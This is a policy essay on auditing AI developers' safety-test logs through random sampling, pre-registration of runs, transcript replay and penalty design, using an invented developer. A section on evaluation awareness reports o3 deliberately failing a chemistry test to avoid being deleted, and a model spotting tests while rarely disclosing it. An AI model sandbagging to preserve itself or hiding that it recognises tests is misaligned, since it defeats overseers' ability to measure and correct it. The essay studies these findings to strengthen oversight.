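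Illinois's SB 315 could provide a legal basis for part of this scheme. It requires leading developers to have independent auditors check whether they follow their published safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If a developer wrote registration and sealing into its framework, the yearly audit would have to check that it had done both.

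### 150 checks on 10,000 runs

The numbers in this example are invented. Birch does 10,000 runs, and its model succeeds in 2,100 of them, or 21%. To avoid the stronger safeguards, Birch records 200 of the successes as failures, altering 2% of the log, and reports a success rate of 19%.

If 2% of records are false, as in the earlier example, 150 random checks have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one false record, or 78% if the auditor recognises only half of the altered runs.

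The honesty condition requires a penalty of only about 5% of the gain when the chance of detection is 95%. If the lie is worth $20 million to Birch, a fine of about $1 million is just enough. California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. If auditors recognise only half of the altered runs, the fine has to be nearly $6 million.

But Birch could have brought the result just below 20% by altering only 101 runs. If the model's true success rate had been 20.1%, altering 11 would have been enough. The table shows how much the number of altered runs matters when the auditor checks 150 runs, with penalties given as multiples of the gain.

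| Runs altered | Chance of exposure if auditors spot every altered run | Penalty needed | Chance of exposure if they spot half | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 95% | 0.05 | 78% | 0.3 |
| 101 | 78% | 0.3 | 53% | 0.9 |
| 11 | 15% | 5.5 | 8% | 12 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 66 | 0.75% | 132 |

Random checks usually expose widespread alteration but can easily miss a few changes that move a close score across a threshold. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 11 altered runs, the auditor would have to check about 2,400. It would take less work to make the safeguards stricter in small steps as the score rises, so that moving from 20.1% to just under 20% gains Birch very little.

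The bottom row also shows why the regulator should have every incident record audited, not just a sample. One false record about a serious incident can matter more than hundreds of false test scores, and there are few enough incidents to check them all.

Auditors can also focus on the records most likely to be false. Birch gains only by recording successes as failures, so an auditor who draws all 150 checks from the 8,100 recorded failures raises the chance of exposure from 95% to 98%. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading some runs that barely passed or failed, and some tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores. Auditors should add these to the random draw. If they replaced 50 of the 150 random checks, the remaining 100 would have only an 87% chance of finding an altered run.

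Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit at their second level would cost $1 million or more. Much of the cost here would be skilled labour. If checking one long run properly takes a day, one person would need about seven months to check 150 runs and more than a year to check 300.

### Runs that never reach the log

Even if every record in the log is genuine, a hash can't reveal a run that Birch never recorded. Birch could rehearse the test in private, find settings that make the model look weak, and then register and log only a test with those settings.

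The regulator can make this harder by giving every planned run a number before it starts. An abandoned run then leaves a gap, and auditors can examine gaps as closely as missing air-quality readings. Birch could still do pilot runs, but it would have to register those too.

Registration also makes excuses less believable, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues about research plans. If someone does restricted research after registration, either the authority misjudged the plan or the researcher went around the system, which is itself a flagrant violation. Similarly, an employee who sees an unregistered test at Birch doesn't have to decide whether the published result is misleading, because failing to register the test already breaks a rule.

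Auditors can also run the test with slightly different settings. If the model succeeds in 19% of runs under Birch's settings but in 30% under several reasonable alternatives, Birch has to explain its choice.

These measures don't guarantee that an auditor will learn about a private rehearsal. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking a company's computing use to find AI systems that it has hidden from auditors, but a few thousand test runs would use far less computing than training a frontier model. The scheme's most serious weakness is that the detection rate d for unlogged runs would depend mostly on employees who are willing to speak up.

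### When honest runs don't repeat

Re-running a test is a poor way to check an individual score. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, repeating an honestly recorded failure will produce a success in half of the repeats. Comparing totals doesn't help much either. With 150 repeats, the measured success rate would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect Birch's 2-point lie.

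Results can vary even when the tester turns off the model's deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

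Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show how unstable answers from an AI model can ruin a carefully planned study. They wanted to use the model to judge other models' work, and set their pass marks in advance. When they sent it identical requests the next day, its answers agreed with the earlier ones at 0.78, below the 0.99 they required. Repeats on the same day agreed at about 0.80, so the delay wasn't the problem. They found similar instability at four providers. Running a model on their own server with software designed for repeatable results helped only until the server got busy.

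The instability might be smaller on other tasks, because here the model had to rank ten items and one small change could spoil the whole ranking. But the result is still a reason not to punish a developer just because a repeat came out differently. Zhu and Zhang calculate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have shown that the pass marks were unreachable. A regulator should similarly measure normal variation before deciding what counts as a suspicious difference.

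Checking the original transcript avoids much of this problem. If the transcript shows the model breaking into the network and the recorded score is "failure", the auditor doesn't need to repeat anything. Birch would have to forge the transcript as well, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a way to detect such a forgery.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses random numbers to choose between likely ones. If Birch records the seed, the starting point for those random numbers, an auditor can feed the transcript through a trusted copy of the model and see which token it would have chosen at each step. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a compressed version after 300 tokens.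 It was worse at detecting small changes when the auditor used different chips from the provider.

For Birch's test, the log would also have to store everything the simulated network sent back, because the model's next step depends on it. Birch could make the auditor's job easier by making registered tests exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a way to do this only for selected work, such as evaluations and audits, without slowing down everything else.

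The check will still flag some honest runs. If it flags 1% of them, an honest developer has a 78% chance of at least one flag in 150 checks. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and a fine should follow only if the auditor confirms that someone changed the record.

### An honest record of a poor test

Suppose Birch tries 100 known jailbreaks on its safeguards and none works. The log is complete and every score is correct. But even if those 100 were typical of what attackers try, the true success rate could be as high as 3%, since that rate would produce no successes in 100 attempts about 5% of the time. Skilled attackers also wouldn't limit themselves to known methods.

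Random checks can't find this problem, because nothing in the log is false. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that developers publish the claim a test supports, not just the raw result. Birch would then have to say "fewer than 3% of attacks like these succeed" instead of "no attack succeeded". The paper also recommends that independent evaluators judge whether a test includes enough attempts and enough kinds of attack, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

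The best time to do this is at registration, while Birch can still change the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists questions that a reviewer could ask, including what the test measures, what claim the result will support, and how the developer will decide which tasks to exclude. The regulator could also reserve a tenth of the runs for tasks that the auditor chooses and keeps secret until the test starts. The test's quality would then depend less on Birch, although the auditor's tasks could also be poor.

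### Models that recognise a test

Even if a developer designs a good test and records it honestly, the model may behave differently because it has recognized that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

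Models may also be getting better at noticing tests without mentioning it. O'Brien cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Birch would not be misreporting if its model did this, because it would not know that the score was wrong. An auditor who repeated the test would probably get the same misleading result. Randomly sampling transcripts could still reveal a problem. If 2.3% of them mention the test, a sample of 150 has a 97% chance of including at least one that does. But the auditor couldn't tell from this how many of the other runs were affected, or what the model would have scored otherwise.

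The regulator could also include records of real work in the log. Birch's staff use the model every day, and if the auditor picks ordinary tasks after the work is finished, the model can't easily recognise them as a test. These records would show whether the model follows instructions and respects limits, but they would reveal less about dangerous abilities, because ordinary work seldom gives a model a reason to use them.

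O'Brien also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent evaluators access to what happens inside a model, and improving safeguards after release. These measures would help auditors interpret the records they draw, but none of them alone makes a low danger score from a suspicious model trustworthy.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have good reasons not to hand over whole logs. Transcripts can reveal how a company builds its models, and a successful run can contain instructions for a cyberattack. The sealing method lets Birch open the 150 selected records and prove that they belong to the log without showing the other 9,850. The auditor can read the selected records at Birch's offices on Birch's computers.

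*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a method that would reveal even less information. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads the test into a protected part of a computer, where neither can see the other's material. The computer then publishes the result with fingerprints of the model and the test. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar method, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

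A company could also prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing anything about the model, but this is usually far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a small model, so proving a 1,000-token answer would take about a month. Guo and colleagues avoid most of this computation by requiring proofs for only a small random sample of answers, and by proving that the answers are close to what the declared model should produce, rather than exactly the same. In their prototype, this slowed the service by about 1%.

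These methods protect secrets from the auditor, but the regulator also has to protect the public from dangerous records. It can't publish a working cyberattack, with or without Birch's name. For such a run, it might publish only the type of task, whether the safeguards were on, the score, and whether an auditor checked it. Outsiders could not verify that record, so publication adds the least scrutiny to the riskiest runs.

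### Five recognisable developers

Removing names gives developers little protection when there are only five of them. If Birch contributes 40,000 runs and the other four contribute 2,500 each, a reader who guesses that a random record is Birch's will be right 80% of the time. The regulator can reduce this to 20% by drawing 100 records from each developer.

Even then, Birch's 100 records might all use the same unusual set of tasks, so a reader who recognised one would recognise the rest. Making the records k-anonymous would remove much of what makes them interesting to researchers.

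Developers also publish safety scores for their models under their own names, so a false low score can impress customers and governments even if the regulator's records are anonymous. The regulator should therefore set the penalty and the number of checks as if every record carried the developer's name.

Researchers could still use the unnamed records to see which kinds of safeguard fail most often across the industry, and because the draw is random, no developer could supply only its best runs. Anonymity might also encourage developers to report near misses that nobody outside the company knows about. The main obstacle to reporting these is fear of bad publicity, and readers couldn't identify the developer by matching the report to a news story.

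### Findings that need a name

Learning that one of five AI models has failing safeguards would not help a hospital choose between them unless it also learned which one. The regulator should therefore withhold developers' names only from records that are useful without them.

| Finding | Named in public? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model in use reaches a danger threshold, or its safeguards fail | Yes | Users and governments have to know which system to restrict |
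| Serious incidents | Yes | The same developer's other systems may have the same fault |
| Altered or missing records, once confirmed | Yes | The risk to its reputation helps to keep a developer honest |
| Refusal to give auditors access | Yes | Otherwise refusing would be safer than lying |
| Each model's overall score, with the number of runs checked | Yes | Readers have to know how far to trust the score |
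| Individual test runs | No | Researchers can study patterns without names |
| Near misses that caused no harm | No | Developers are more likely to report them |

The regulator has to define "serious" in advance, or developers will argue about it afterward. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, offers one possible definition. It counts theft of a model and loss of control over one as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. Both cover some kinds of deception by a model.

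Sometimes the regulator should publish the name right away but delay the details. If an auditor finds a jailbreak that still works, the public can learn that Birch's safeguards are inadequate without learning how to bypass them. Withholding the name for three months, as with LIBOR submissions, would be a mistake because people might keep using a dangerous system during that time.

Naming developers when publishing serious findings also gives them more reason to hide such findings, so the regulator needs more checks, larger penalties and better protection for employees who report hidden incidents.

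### Sampling checks on computing use

Researchers have also proposed random checks on how developers use their computing power, which could support an international agreement to limit the training of dangerous models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that a developer could not keep some of its chips out of the sample.

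Sampling suits this problem well because training a frontier model takes many chips. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a developer's chips, inspecting 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The developer could lower that chance by using fewer chips, but training would then take much longer. Birch, by contrast, might have to alter only 11 runs to change a close result.

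Newer designs check the data going into and out of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues would attach devices to every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world, and these would hash all the traffic. An inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, however much traffic there was. That is a tiny fraction of the billions of records a data centre might have, but almost a third of Birch's log. The design has not yet been built, and it assumes that someone is physically monitoring the building for hidden connections.

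With so many records, even a weak check can work. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an AI company cheats on 10% of its customers' requests, and each check detects a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. About 3,000 checks then give a 95% chance of catching the company. If an auditor used the same check on all 10,000 runs in Birch's log, 200 of which were altered, the chance of exposing the lie would be only 87%. Safety tests have fewer records to draw from, so they need better checks.

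Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must confirm both that a developer's declared computing was what the developer claimed and that there was no undeclared computing. Birch's auditor similarly has to detect both altered runs and unlogged runs. Random sampling can detect only the altered runs, because an unlogged run has no record to draw.

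For declared work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses keeping a register of jobs and repeating parts of some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to fool such a partial repeat, and they list this as an unsolved problem. For undeclared work, they propose several independent sources of evidence, including power meters, devices on network cables, interviews and intelligence agencies.

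They consider whistleblower programmes one of the few options ready to use now, but note that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. That makes whistleblowers more useful against hidden training runs than against hidden tests. Training a large model in secret would probably involve dozens of employees, whereas two or three could rehearse a safety test.
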